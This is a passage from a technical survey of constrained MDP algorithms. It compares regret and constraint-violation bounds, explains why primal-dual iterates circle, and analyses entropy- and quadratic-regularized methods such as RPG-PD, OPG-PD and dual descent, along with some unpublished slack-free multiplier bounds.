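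The result for random constraints assumes neither slack nor bounded multipliers. It still requires a point that is feasible in expectation, independent and identically distributed constraints, and losses that do not depend on the constraint draws. The set, the slopes and the constraint values must be bounded, and the algorithm takes $D$, $L$ and $G$ as inputs. The constants are also large. When $D = L = G = 1$, the explicit violation bound exceeds the trivial bound $T$ until about round 29,000, while the bound of Sinha and Vaze exceeds it until about round 1,100.

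### Unknown transitions and partial feedback

In a CMDP, the gradient of the cost is the whole cost vector, and a learner that does not know the transition probabilities also does not know the set of occupancy measures. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where this set is unknown. In its main setting, rewards come from a fixed distribution, and the learner sees them only for the state-action pairs it visits. The costs are adversarial, and the learner sees them in full after each episode.

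OMDPD builds confidence intervals for the transitions, as OptCMDP does, and optimizes over all occupancy measures consistent with them. It adds the clipped cost, multiplied by the exponential weight, to the estimated loss and updates the occupancy measure by mirror descent, using the previous gradient to predict the next one. The analysis splits regret and violation into estimation error, which it bounds with the confidence intervals as in OptCMDP, and optimization error, which it bounds with the potential argument of Sinha and Vaze. Over $K$ episodes, regret and strong violation are both of order $\sqrt K$ up to logarithmic factors.

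The same algorithm handles random costs without an adaptive regularizer. It penalizes the plan using optimistic cost estimates like those of OptCMDP, rather than a single random cost vector, so with high probability the truly optimal policy incurs no penalty even after clipping. The method can therefore bound the strong sum of expected excesses, which Yu and colleagues do not.

As printed, the paper's combined loss subtracts $\tfrac12\|q-q_k\|^2$, which makes it nonconvex, although the regret bound for mirror descent relies on convexity. The potential argument does not need this term. The paper also lists Efroni and colleagues as assuming Slater's condition and bounding only weak violation, which is true of their dual methods but not of OptCMDP. So for random costs, the improvement over OptCMDP is only a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the estimation error.

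The experiment adds little support. In its adversarial part, Zhu and colleagues draw costs in each of 3,000 episodes from seven values symmetric around zero, with a limit of zero. If the simulation followed this description exactly, there is practically no chance that any policy is feasible in every episode. Any policy chosen before the draw would exceed the limit by a constant amount per episode on average, so strong violation would grow linearly. They report sublinear growth, so the simulation probably differed from its description.

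Roy and Das (2026), in *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend the approach to bandit feedback, the most restrictive kind, in which the learner sees losses and costs only along the path it takes. Losses and constraints are adversarial, and transitions are unknown. They map the CMDP to the problem of Sinha and Vaze and prove that regret and strong violation are of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. They assume neither Slater's condition nor access to a strictly feasible policy. If the transitions are known, the regret bound has no logarithmic factors. They also cover the other combinations of known or unknown transitions with full or bandit feedback.

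Clipping makes bandit feedback harder to use. Whether a plan exceeds the limit depends on its expected cost, but an episode reveals the cost of only one random path. In the two-action example with limit 0.25, the plan $x=0.25$ has an expected excess of zero. Its observed excess is 0.75 a quarter of the time and $-0.25$ otherwise, so clipping each observation would give this feasible plan an average violation of 0.1875 per episode. Roy and Das construct biased estimators of the subgradient (the generalization of a gradient to functions with kinks, such as clipped costs).

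Their algorithms need one Euclidean projection per episode, which is simpler than the LP of OptCMDP or the nonlinear program of WC-OPS but not necessarily fast. Projecting onto a box or a probability simplex takes little computation, but projecting onto a set of occupancy measures requires solving a quadratic program with at least as many variables as the LP of OptCMDP-bonus.

### The benchmark that is feasible in every round

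The impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues, which *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* restates for CMDPs, applies to a benchmark that satisfies the constraints only on average. The positive results use other benchmarks, so they do not contradict it.

| Result | Constraints | Benchmark must be feasible | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mannor and colleagues | adversarial | on average over the run | not both sublinear | not both sublinear |
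| Mahdavi and colleagues | fixed and known | under the fixed constraints | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{3/4}$, weak |
| Sinha and Vaze | adversarial | in every round | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T\log T$, strong |
| Yu and colleagues | random | in expectation | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T\log T$, weak |
| Yu and colleagues, clipped version | adversarial | in every round | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T\log T$, strong |
| Zhu and colleagues | random | in expectation | $\sqrt K$ up to logs | $\sqrt K$ up to logs, strong |
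| Zhu and colleagues | adversarial | in every episode | $\sqrt K$ up to logs | $\sqrt K$ up to logs, strong |

The rates of Roy and Das also cannot hold against the average benchmark, because their setting includes the game of Mannor and colleagues. They build on the argument of Sinha and Vaze, which requires a policy that is feasible in every episode.

Such a policy may not exist, or it may earn very little. Suppose the limit in the two-action example is 0.25 in 9,999 episodes and 0 in one. The only policy feasible in every episode never plays fast and earns nothing. A policy that plays fast a quarter of the time earns 2,500 and exceeds the limit once, by 0.25. A learner could earn nothing and still have zero regret against the first policy.

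The proof for Sinha and Vaze's algorithm gives a stronger guarantee here than the theorem states. In the proof, a comparison point that violates the constraint in round $t$ adds the penalty $\lambda_t[g_t(x)]_+$ to the regret bound. The always-safe policy is feasible throughout, so the bound on $Q_T$ still holds and keeps $\lambda_t$ below about 51. In the original units, the single bad episode adds at most about 13 to the bound of 202, so the learner's total reward is at least about 2,285. But each further episode with a limit of 0 can add another 13, and after about 180 of them the bound no longer guarantees any reward.

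## Entropy and quadratic regularization with a known model: RPG-PD and dual descent

The online methods above bound totals over a whole run, but deploying a single policy requires a last iterate that is itself nearly optimal and nearly feasible. Finding one is hard even when the algorithm knows the transition probabilities and can compute every expected total exactly, as all the methods below assume. The iterates of a plain primal-dual method circle the solution instead of approaching it. The usual fix adds two small terms to the Lagrangian: an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. Mahdavi and colleagues used the quadratic term to avoid capping the multiplier. It can also remove the need for a cap in last-iterate guarantees, although the papers below still assume Slater's condition.

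### Why the iterates circle

In the two-action example, the Lagrangian is $p-\lambda(p-\zeta)$, and its saddle point is $p=\zeta$, $\lambda=1$. With $x=p-\zeta$ and $y=\lambda-1$ it becomes $\zeta-xy$. If the policy takes a gradient step up while the multiplier takes one down, both of size $\eta$, then

$$x' = x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step follows the tangent of a circle around the saddle point, so it ends slightly outside the circle. A smaller step slows the drift outward but does not reverse it. The average of points spread around a circle is close to its center, so mixture policies approximate the solution even though the last iterates do not.

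Even at the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, where both actions are equally good, solving the ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda^*c$ may return a policy that violates the constraint. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, discuss the mistake of assuming otherwise under the name "scalarization fallacy". In an experiment on this in *ReLOAD* (2023), optimizing the mixed reward at the optimal multiplier did not match a method that keeps adjusting the multiplier.

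Adding a quadratic regularizer of weight $\tau$ for each player pulls both toward a new saddle point nearby. Each step multiplies the squared distance to that point by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$. This factor is below 1 only if $\eta<2\tau/(1+\tau^2)$, so weak regularization requires small steps. Even with the best step size, the factor is $1/(1+\tau^2)$, so halving the distance at $\tau=0.01$ takes about 13,900 steps.

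### The regularized saddle point

For policies the standard regularizer is entropy. Let $\mathcal H(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ over the actions taken. It is 0 for a policy that never randomizes and at most $\ln A/(1-\gamma)$ for $A$ actions. The regularized Lagrangian is

$$V_r^\pi+\tau\,\mathcal H(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i(V_{c_i}^\pi-b_i)+\frac\mu2\|\lambda\|^2,$$

which the policy maximizes and the multiplier minimizes over $\lambda\ge0$. The entropy bonus gives every $\lambda$ a single best policy $\pi_\lambda$, which plays each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by $\tau$. Small price changes now shift probabilities gradually, where previously the best response jumped from one pure action to the other. The quadratic term makes the best multiplier unique as well.

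Let $D_\tau(\lambda)$ be the maximum over policies of the first three terms, let $\lambda_\mu$ minimize $D_\tau(\lambda)+\frac\mu2\|\lambda\|^2$, and let $\pi_\mu$ be the best policy at $\lambda_\mu$. At the minimum, the derivative $b_i-V_{c_i}^{\pi_\mu}+\mu\lambda_{\mu,i}$ is zero if $\lambda_{\mu,i}>0$ and nonnegative if $\lambda_{\mu,i}=0$. In both cases

$$[V_{c_i}^{\pi_\mu}-b_i]_+=\mu\,\lambda_{\mu,i}.$$

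Lu and colleagues prove, without assuming strict feasibility, that the regularized solution exceeds each limit by exactly $\mu$ times that constraint's multiplier. A bound on the multiplier therefore also bounds the violation.

### A multiplier bound that needs only feasibility

Lu and colleagues use a strictly feasible policy to bound $\lambda_\mu$. Their proof drops the term $\frac\mu2\|\lambda_\mu\|^2$ because it is nonnegative. Keeping this term gives a bound that does not require slack. The bound derived below is not a published theorem.

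Let $\pi$ be any feasible policy. Its excess costs are not positive, so the price terms cannot lower its value, and

$$V_r^\pi+\tau\mathcal H(\pi)+\frac\mu2\|\lambda_\mu\|^2\;\le\;D_\tau(\lambda_\mu)+\frac\mu2\|\lambda_\mu\|^2\;\le\;D_\tau(0)=\max_{\pi'}\big(V_r^{\pi'}+\tau\mathcal H(\pi')\big).$$

The second inequality holds because $\lambda_\mu$ is the minimizer and $\lambda=0$ is a candidate. If $B$ bounds the range of $V_r+\tau\mathcal H$, which is at most $(1+\tau\ln A)/(1-\gamma)$, then

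$$\|\lambda_\mu\|\le\sqrt{2B/\mu}\qquad\text{and}\qquad [V_{c_i}^{\pi_\mu}-b_i]_+\le\sqrt{2B\mu}.$$

The reward of $\pi_\mu$ falls short of the constrained optimum by at most $\tau\ln A/(1-\gamma)$, which follows from comparing the two policies at the multiplier $\lambda_\mu$.

If $D_\tau$ itself has a minimizer $\lambda^*$, a better bound is available. Adding the penalty can only pull the solution toward zero, so $\|\lambda_\mu\|\le\|\lambda^*\|$ and each violation is at most $\mu\|\lambda^*\|$. Such a minimizer may not exist when $\tau>0$, as the next example shows. But a feasible finite CMDP always has an optimal multiplier $\lambda^{\rm LP}$ without entropy, and entropy changes the dual function by at most $\tau\ln A/(1-\gamma)$. Comparing $\lambda_\mu$ with $\lambda^{\rm LP}$ therefore gives

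$$\|\lambda_\mu\|^2\;\le\;\|\lambda^{\rm LP}\|^2+\frac{2\tau\ln A}{\mu(1-\gamma)}.$$

When $\tau = \mu$, the constraint violation is of order $\mu$ for any fixed problem, even when the slack is zero. The constant depends on how much reward can be gained per unit of additional cost.

These two bounds correspond to the $T^{3/4}$ and $\sqrt T$ violation rates of Mahdavi and colleagues, who give their quadratic term a weight of order $1/\sqrt T$.

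The square-root bound is nearly sharp. Suppose the cost limit is 0, the safe action has reward and cost 0, and the other action has reward 1 and cost 0.1. With $\tau=\mu=0.01$, the regularized policy plays the costly action with probability 0.97 and exceeds the limit by 0.097, while the bound $\sqrt{2B\mu}$ is 0.142. The multiplier would have to reach $\lambda^{\rm LP}=10$ to offset the costly action's reward, and the penalty on the multiplier keeps it below that value.

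### Entropy without the quadratic term

In the original two-action example the best regularized response to a price $\lambda$ is $p=1/(1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau})$. Setting $p=\zeta$ gives the optimal multiplier with entropy alone:

$$\lambda^*=1+\tau\ln\frac{1-\zeta}{\zeta}.$$

This grows without bound as the slack shrinks to zero. At $\zeta=0$ the dual function is $\tau\ln(1+e^{(1-\lambda)/\tau})$, which decreases toward 0 as $\lambda$ grows and has no minimizer. Without entropy, $\lambda=1$ was optimal. Entropy makes the problem worse because its bonus per unit of probability grows without limit as the fast action's probability approaches zero, so no finite multiplier makes that probability exactly zero.

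Adding the quadratic term restores a finite solution, which satisfies $p=\zeta+\mu\lambda$. With $\tau=\mu=0.01$:

| Slack $\zeta$ | Multiplier, entropy alone | Multiplier, both terms | Violation, both terms | Multiplier bound from slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.010 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.010 | 201 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.010 | 2 million |
| 0 | none | 1.05 | 0.010 | infinite |

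The last column is the bound $(2+2\tau\ln A)/\zeta$ that Lu and colleagues use, with the discount factor removed because the example has one step. At $\zeta=0$, the general slack-free bounds are 14.2 for the multiplier and 0.142 for the violation, while the bounds based on $\lambda^{\rm LP}=1$ are 1.54 and 0.015.

The algorithm still works in this example with entropy regularization alone. If the multiplier rises by $\beta p$ at each step, it keeps growing like $\tau\ln t$, and the violation falls roughly like $\tau/(\beta t)$. After 10,000 steps with $\beta=\tau=0.01$, the violation is about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than with both terms. However, convergence bounds for dual descent contain the squared norm of the optimal multiplier, so they guarantee nothing at zero slack.

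### RPG-PD: both terms in a single loop

Ding and colleagues build these regularizers into the regularized policy gradient primal-dual method (RPG-PD). It uses the same weight for both terms, $\mu=\tau$, and updates the policy and multiplier together with the same step size. They state it for one constraint. Apart from a restriction on the policy, the updates are

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)},$$

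$$\lambda_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{[0,U]}\big[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_t+\eta(V_c^{\pi_t}-b)\big],\qquad U=\frac1{(1-\gamma)\zeta}.$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_t$. It weights costs by $\lambda_t$ and includes the policy's entropy at later steps. The policy update favors actions with high values, and the exponent $1-\eta\tau$ pulls the probabilities back toward uniform. The multiplier update is the same as Mahdavi and colleagues', with a cap added.

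The restriction keeps every action's probability at least $\epsilon_0/A$. Without it, the entropy term $-\ln\pi_t(a\mid s)$ could become arbitrarily large, and the proof requires bounded updates. The bound depends only logarithmically on $\epsilon_0$, so $\epsilon_0$ can be very small.

The analysis tracks a distance $\Phi_t$ between the iterates and the regularized saddle point. It adds half the squared error in the multiplier to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, which it weights by how often the regularized optimal policy visits each state. The theorem gives

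$$\Phi_{t+1}\le e^{-\eta\tau t}\,\Phi_1+\frac\eta\tau\,C^2,$$

where $C$ bounds the size of the updates. This has the same structure as the circle calculation: regularization shrinks the distance at rate $\eta\tau$, and the finite step size adds an error of order $\eta/\tau$. To bring reward shortfall and violation below $\varepsilon$, Ding and colleagues choose $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon^2$ and $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon^4$. The method then needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ iterations, up to logarithms.

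The guarantee depends on the slack $\zeta$ through $U$. When $\zeta$ is small, $C$ is about $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta)$, and the step size must shrink as $C^2$ grows to keep the final error small. The hidden constant in the $1/\varepsilon^6$ rate therefore grows like $1/\zeta^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\zeta=0.1$, $C^2$ is about a million.

Ding and colleagues also obtain a last policy with no violation at all by tightening the limit slightly, which really does require slack.

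### Optimism instead of regularization

A different fix leaves the Lagrangian alone and changes the step. The optimistic policy gradient primal-dual method (OPG-PD), from the same paper, keeps a base point $(\hat\pi_t,\hat\lambda_t)$. It first predicts where the next step will lead, using the previous gradient, and then moves the base point using the gradient at the predicted point:

$$\pi_t=\mathrm{Proj}[\hat\pi_t+\eta Q_{t-1}],\qquad \hat\pi_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}[\hat\pi_t+\eta Q_t],$$

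$$\lambda_t=\mathrm{Proj}[\hat\lambda_t+\eta(V_c^{\pi_{t-1}}-b)],\qquad \hat\lambda_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}[\hat\lambda_t+\eta(V_c^{\pi_t}-b)].$$

The policy projections act on each state separately and return a probability distribution over actions. $Q_t$ has no entropy term.

On the circle, the gradient evaluated at a point slightly ahead is turned inward, which more than offsets the outward drift. As long as the projections have no effect, the squared distance is eventually multiplied by $(1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2})/2$ at each step. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance halves about every 137 steps, while under the plain method it grows by 0.5% per step. Because there is no regularizer to bias the solution, the iterates approach the true optimum.

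In a CMDP with several states the argument is harder, because expected reward is not concave in the action probabilities and the best constrained policy depends on the starting distribution. Ding and colleagues prove that OPG-PD still converges linearly, meaning that the squared distance to the set of saddle points is multiplied by at most $1/(1+C)$ at each step, where the constant $C$ differs from the one for RPG-PD. They give the number of iterations as order $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$. The result assumes Slater's condition, coverage, and that all optimal policies have the same state visitation frequencies.

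The fixed factor can be extremely close to 1. $C$ contains the square of an unspecified problem-dependent constant $c$, which has no positive lower bound across problems. $C$ also shrinks like $\zeta^2$ for small slack and falls with the smallest starting probability. With 20 equally likely starting states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, a slack of 1 and $c=1$, the theorem guarantees a reduction by a factor of $e$ only after more than $10^{22}$ iterations. Lu and colleagues describe this rate as depending on potentially unbounded constants. For any realistic accuracy, the $1/\varepsilon^6$ guarantee may be better.

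*ReLOAD* applies optimism to occupancy measures, where the Lagrangian is linear in each player's variable. It proves that the occupancy measure and the multiplier converge jointly in the last iterate for step sizes below 1/2, but gives no rate. It does not cap the multiplier. Any feasible finite CMDP has a saddle point, even when $\zeta=0$, so the iterates still have a saddle point to converge to without slack.

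### Dual descent and the coverage assumption

Dual descent nearly solves the entropy-regularized MDP at the current Lagrange multipliers, then takes one gradient step on the dual function, rather than updating the policy and multipliers together. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021) introduced this version for CMDPs in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*. Entropy makes the optimal policy for given multipliers unique, so the dual function is differentiable, and its gradient is the difference between each limit and that policy's cost. They also show that the gradient changes smoothly with the multipliers. An error of $\Delta$ in the dual value then means an error of order $\sqrt{\Delta/\tau}$ in the policy's reward and costs.

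Smoothness allows Nesterov acceleration, a form of gradient descent with momentum, whose error here is of order $1/(\tau T^2)$ after $T$ steps. The policy's error is then of order $1/(\tau T)$. The entropy bonus adds a bias of order $\tau$, so a total error of $\varepsilon$ requires $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon$ and $T$ of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Each step runs an inner loop of natural policy gradient, which uses an exponential update like RPG-PD's and needs only logarithmically many iterations.

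Ying and colleagues assume Slater's condition, strong duality with an attained optimal multiplier, and coverage. Slater's condition bounds the multiplier. The duality assumption fails in the two-action example at zero slack, where no finite multiplier is optimal. Coverage means that every policy visits every state with discounted frequency at least $d>0$. They need it because their distance between policies weights all states equally, while the entropy bonus weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Large changes in behavior at a rarely visited state therefore barely affect the objective. Coverage holds if every state has positive starting probability, but the value of $d$ guaranteed this way is at most $(1-\gamma)/S$, and their smoothness constant contains $1/d$.

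Lu and colleagues remove $d$ by comparing action values instead of visit frequencies. If the multiplier changes from $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$, the reward in any state changes by at most $\|\lambda-\lambda'\|_1$, so the optimal regularized action values change by at most $\|\lambda-\lambda'\|_1/(1-\gamma)$. This holds in every state, however rarely visited. The best policy is an exponential function of these values divided by $\tau$, so its action probabilities in any state change by a total of at most

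$$\frac{\|\lambda-\lambda'\|_1}{\tau(1-\gamma)}.$$

A policy change of this size in every state can change an expected total cost by at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as much. The gradient of the dual function is therefore Lipschitz with constant

$$G_\tau=\frac{m}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}$$

for $m$ constraints, with no coverage assumption and no dependence on the number of states. For 1,000 equally likely starting states, 10 actions, one constraint and $\gamma=0.99$, the constant of Ying and colleagues is about 1.4 million times larger, if $d$ has its guaranteed value.

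Plain gradient descent on this smooth dual needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ policy updates. Lu and colleagues bring the number down to $1/\varepsilon^2$ without acceleration by adding the quadratic term. With a dual step size $\beta$, the update is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_\Lambda\big[(1-\beta\mu)\lambda_t+\beta(V_c^{\pi_t}-b)\big].$$

Each step now multiplies the distance to $\lambda_\mu$ by about $1-\beta\mu/2$. With $\beta$, $\tau$ and $\mu$ all of order $\varepsilon$, convergence takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The quadratic term also makes the effect of earlier gradient errors decay, whereas plain descent averages these errors over the whole run.

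The theorem for RPG-PD assumes only Slater's condition, and Ding and colleagues say explicitly that it does not require an exploratory starting distribution. Lu and colleagues nevertheless list RPG-PD in their comparison as requiring coverage. Among the methods of Ding and colleagues, OPG-PD is the one that needs coverage.

### Following a moving target with one policy step

The inner loop is a nuisance in practice, because the user has to decide when each regularized MDP is solved well enough. Lu and colleagues show that a single policy update per price step is enough if it starts from the previous policy. They set the policy step size to $(1-\gamma)/\tau$, which turns the natural policy gradient update into

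$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q_\tau(s,a)/\tau},$$

where $Q_\tau$ contains the regularized action values of the old policy at the new price.

Each price has its own best policy, so the algorithm is chasing a target that moves when the price does. The tracking error $\Phi_t$ in this argument combines the gap in action values with the gap in log-probabilities between the current policy and its target. One update gives

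$$\Phi_{t+1}\le\frac{1+\gamma}2\Big(\Phi_t+\frac{2m\,\|\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_t\|_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big).$$

Each update removes a fixed share of the error, and the change in the dual variable adds an amount of order $\beta$, so the error eventually settles at order $\beta$. (The paper's main text gives the change in the dual variable as order $\beta\mu$, but the proof and the final rates use $\beta$.)

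The rate follows from tracing that error through to the policy:

- A tracking error of order $\beta$ causes an error of order $\beta/\tau$ in the dual gradient.
- The multiplier forgets at rate $\beta\mu$ per step, so its own error settles at order $\beta/(\tau\mu)$.
- The best policy responds to price errors with sensitivity $1/\tau$, which makes the error in reward and cost of order $\beta/(\tau^2\mu)$.

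When $\tau$ and $\mu$ are of order $\varepsilon$, the last quantity is below $\varepsilon$ if $\beta$ is of order $\varepsilon^4$. The number of steps is then of order $1/(\beta\mu)$, which is $1/\varepsilon^5$.

Starting from a more accurate policy reduces this total. Near its target, the policy update converges quadratically, so an error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0001. Lu and colleagues first solve the regularized MDP accurately with the multiplier at zero, which takes only logarithmically many updates, and then keep $\beta$ small enough that the policy never leaves the region of fast convergence. With one policy update per multiplier update, the log-probability error stays at order $(\beta/\tau)^2$. This allows $\beta$ to be of order $\varepsilon^{2.5}$, and the total falls to $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$. With $K$ policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent is $2+3/2^K$, so $K=2$ gives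 2.75 and $K=3$ gives 2.375.

After the last multiplier update, the algorithm fixes the multiplier and runs a few more policy updates, again logarithmically many, to recover the corresponding policy. It returns that policy.

### Where slack remains, and what the bound would change

None of these improvements touches Slater's condition. Every convergence theorem that Lu and colleagues prove assumes it, and the set $\Lambda$ onto which they project caps each multiplier at

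$$\frac{2+2\tau\ln A}{(1-\gamma)\,\zeta_i},$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the margin that some strictly feasible policy leaves under limit $i$. The user has to supply this cap. It also appears in the analysis of the violation, through $\mu\lambda_{\mu,i}$, and in the reward bound, where it multiplies the error in the multiplier.

The derivation above suggests replacing the cap with $\sqrt{2B/\mu}$, which depends only on quantities the user knows. This can be smaller than the cap from Slater's condition. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\mu=0.01$ and small $\tau$, the new cap is about 141. The Slater cap is larger than that whenever the slack is below 1.4, in a problem whose total costs can reach 100, and it is 2,000 at a slack of 0.1.

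The proofs still seem to hold after the replacement. The smoothness constant is valid for every nonnegative multiplier. A larger cap affects the inner loop and the initial error only logarithmically. It enters the multiplier's change per step as $\mu$ times the cap, which is of order $\sqrt\mu$ and therefore harmless. The factor in the reward bound can be avoided, because the argument that limits how much the cost changes when the multiplier moves also applies to the reward.

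The rates depend on the kind of guarantee. For a fixed problem, $\tau$ and $\mu$ can stay at order $\varepsilon$. The exponents do not change, and the constant in the violation depends on $\|\lambda^{\rm LP}\|$ instead of $1/\zeta$. Guaranteeing violation below $\varepsilon$ in every feasible problem, however steep its trade-off, requires using the bound $\sqrt{2B\mu}$ and choosing $\mu$ of order $\varepsilon^2$. Repeating the steps above with this value gives the last column.

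| Policy updates per price step | Proved under Slater's condition | Derived, fixed problem | Derived, all feasible problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| logarithmically many | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ |
| one | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | $1/\varepsilon^7$ |
| one, after an accurate start | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | $1/\varepsilon^5$ |

The same identity would even improve the published exponent for RPG-PD. With slack, the violation at the regularized saddle point is of order $\tau$, so $\tau$ could be of order $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, and the bound would fall from $1/\varepsilon^6$ to $1/\varepsilon^4$. With the slack-free cap, which makes the updates larger, the bound would be $1/\varepsilon^5$ for a fixed problem, provided that $\epsilon_0$ is small enough.

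With one constraint, the dependence on slack can be removed with almost no extra computation. Ying and colleagues find the multiplier by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half in which the dual gradient changes sign. This takes of order $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ policy updates. The length of their starting interval is proportional to $1/\zeta$, so it is infinite when the slack $\zeta$ is zero. Adding the quadratic term and starting from $[0,\sqrt{2B/\mu}]$ would keep the logarithmic rate, even with $\mu$ of order $\varepsilon^2$. Bisection has no direct counterpart for several constraints, which is where the gradient methods are useful despite their slower rates.

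### Experiments

Ding and colleagues compare their two methods, RPG-PD and OPG-PD, with NPG-PD, an unregularized natural policy gradient method, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller. All four use a step size of 0.1 and a uniform starting distribution, and RPG-PD uses $\tau=0.08$. NPG-PD oscillates and ends with a policy that violates the constraint. RPG-PD oscillates at first and then settles, OPG-PD hardly oscillates, and both satisfy the constraint at the end. OPG-PD reaches the highest reward of the four, and RPG-PD's reward is slightly lower because of its regularization. PID Lagrangian is also stable, but its reward is far from optimal.

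The step size of 0.1 is well above what the theory allows. OPG-PD's theorem requires $\eta\le(1-\gamma)^3/(4A)$, and even with just two actions, 0.1 meets this bound only if the discount factor is below about 0.07. The good behavior of OPG-PD is therefore evidence that the theorem's worst-case constants are very pessimistic, but it does not test them.

Lu and colleagues test the version with one policy update per dual update, after 50 initial policy updates. They compare it with RPG-PD, ReLOAD, the accelerated method of Ying and colleagues, and two other last-iterate methods: the regularized primal-dual method of Müller and colleagues, and PQA-ALM, which uses an augmented Lagrangian, meaning one with an extra quadratic penalty on constraint violation. They tune each method by grid search and keep the best setting whose final violation is at most 0.001. Their method approaches zero optimality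 gap and zero violation fastest, without oscillating. Ignoring constants, its theorem would require a dual step size of about $3\times10^{-8}$ and some 30 billion iterations at $\varepsilon=0.001$, so the tuned runs support the method's practical performance more than its theoretical convergence rate.

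## Learning an unknown environment with stabilized multipliers

The methods of the previous section assume known transition probabilities, so they can compute a long sequence of policies and deploy only the last. A learner in an unknown environment has to deploy the policies it tries to collect data. If those policies, and not just their average, approach the constrained optimum, then most episodes are nearly safe and nearly optimal. Müller and colleagues used this convergence to obtain strong bounds for an efficient primal-dual method, but at a slow rate. A later method reaches the optimal rate by changing how it updates the multiplier.

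### From a convergence rate to a regret exponent

Suppose the policy in episode $k$ falls at most $\varepsilon_k$ short of the optimal reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon_k$. Strong regret and strong violation over $K$ episodes are then both at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_K$. If, for every $\varepsilon$, the policies in a single run get within $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon^p$ episodes and stay there, then $\varepsilon_k$ is of order $k^{-1/p}$. For $p>1$ the sum is of order $K^{1-1/p}$, which is $\sqrt K$ for $p=2$ and $K^{5/6}$ for $p=6$.

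Methods with a fixed regularization weight $\tau$ do not quite have this property, because they settle near the regularized solution and stop improving. In the two-action example with $\zeta=0.25$ and $\tau=0.01$, violation settles at 0.010 per episode, which adds up to about 100 over 10,000 episodes and 10,000 over a million, not counting the start-up. The learner must therefore choose $\tau$ according to $K$. A method that takes $1/\varepsilon^p$ episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ and then stays there has strong sums of order $1/\varepsilon^p+\varepsilon K$. The best choice is $\varepsilon=K^{-1/(p+1)}$, which gives $K^{p/(p+1)}$. The $1/\varepsilon^6$ rate of RPG-PD with a known model thus corresponds to $K^{6/7}$, slightly worse than $K^{5/6}$.

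The strong sums are also of order $K^{1-1/p}$ if, for all $\varepsilon$ simultaneously, at most $C/\varepsilon^p$ episodes have an error above $\varepsilon$. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which a 2024 method by Kitamura and colleagues has such a guarantee with $p=7$, which corresponds to $K^{6/7}$.

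The conversion does not work in reverse. A learner that plays an unsafe policy only in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has strong violation of order $\log K$, but its run may end on one of those episodes. A strong bound still implies that most of the policies are good, by the counting argument given for OptCMDP, so a policy from a randomly chosen episode is probably nearly safe. A weak bound does not guarantee that any policy in the run is good. For example, in the run of the dual method in the first section, every policy was either entirely fast or entirely safe.

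### Optimistic updates with regularization

The algorithm of Müller and colleagues applies the regularized updates of RPG-PD to estimated values. As in OptCMDP-bonus, it starts from the averages of past observations, adds a bonus to each reward and subtracts it from each cost. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6SAH(m+1)K/\delta)}{2n}}+H\sqrt{\frac{2S+2\ln(3SAHK/\delta)}{n}}.$$

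The first part covers errors in the reward or cost, and the second covers errors in the transition probabilities. The entropy term also needs a bonus, because the learner knows its own action probabilities exactly but doesn't know which states it will reach. This bonus is the second part multiplied by $\ln A$.

The learner uses these estimates to compute optimistic costs and action values for its current policy $\pi_k$, then substitutes them for the exact ones in RPG-PD's updates. As before, $\eta$ is the step size, $\tau$ the regularization weight and $U$ the cap on each multiplier. Each episode requires one policy evaluation for the reward, one for each cost and one for entropy. Because the policy is fixed during evaluation, the learner can work backward from the last step and truncate every estimate to its possible range. Efroni and colleagues could not do this in the linear program of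 OptCMDP-bonus.

RPG-PD also keeps every action's probability above a small minimum. Müller and colleagues point out that this requires solving a convex program in every iteration. They drop the minimum and instead control the entropy term in the proof by weighting its square by the action's probability $q$. When $q$ is one in a million, $\ln^2(1/q)$ is about 191, but $q\ln^2(1/q)$ is about 0.0002.

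### The contraction and its errors

The proof follows the same kind of distance $\Phi_k$ to the regularized saddle point $(\pi_\tau,\lambda_\tau)$ as the one for RPG-PD, which combines the divergence between policies with the squared error in the multipliers. One episode changes it by
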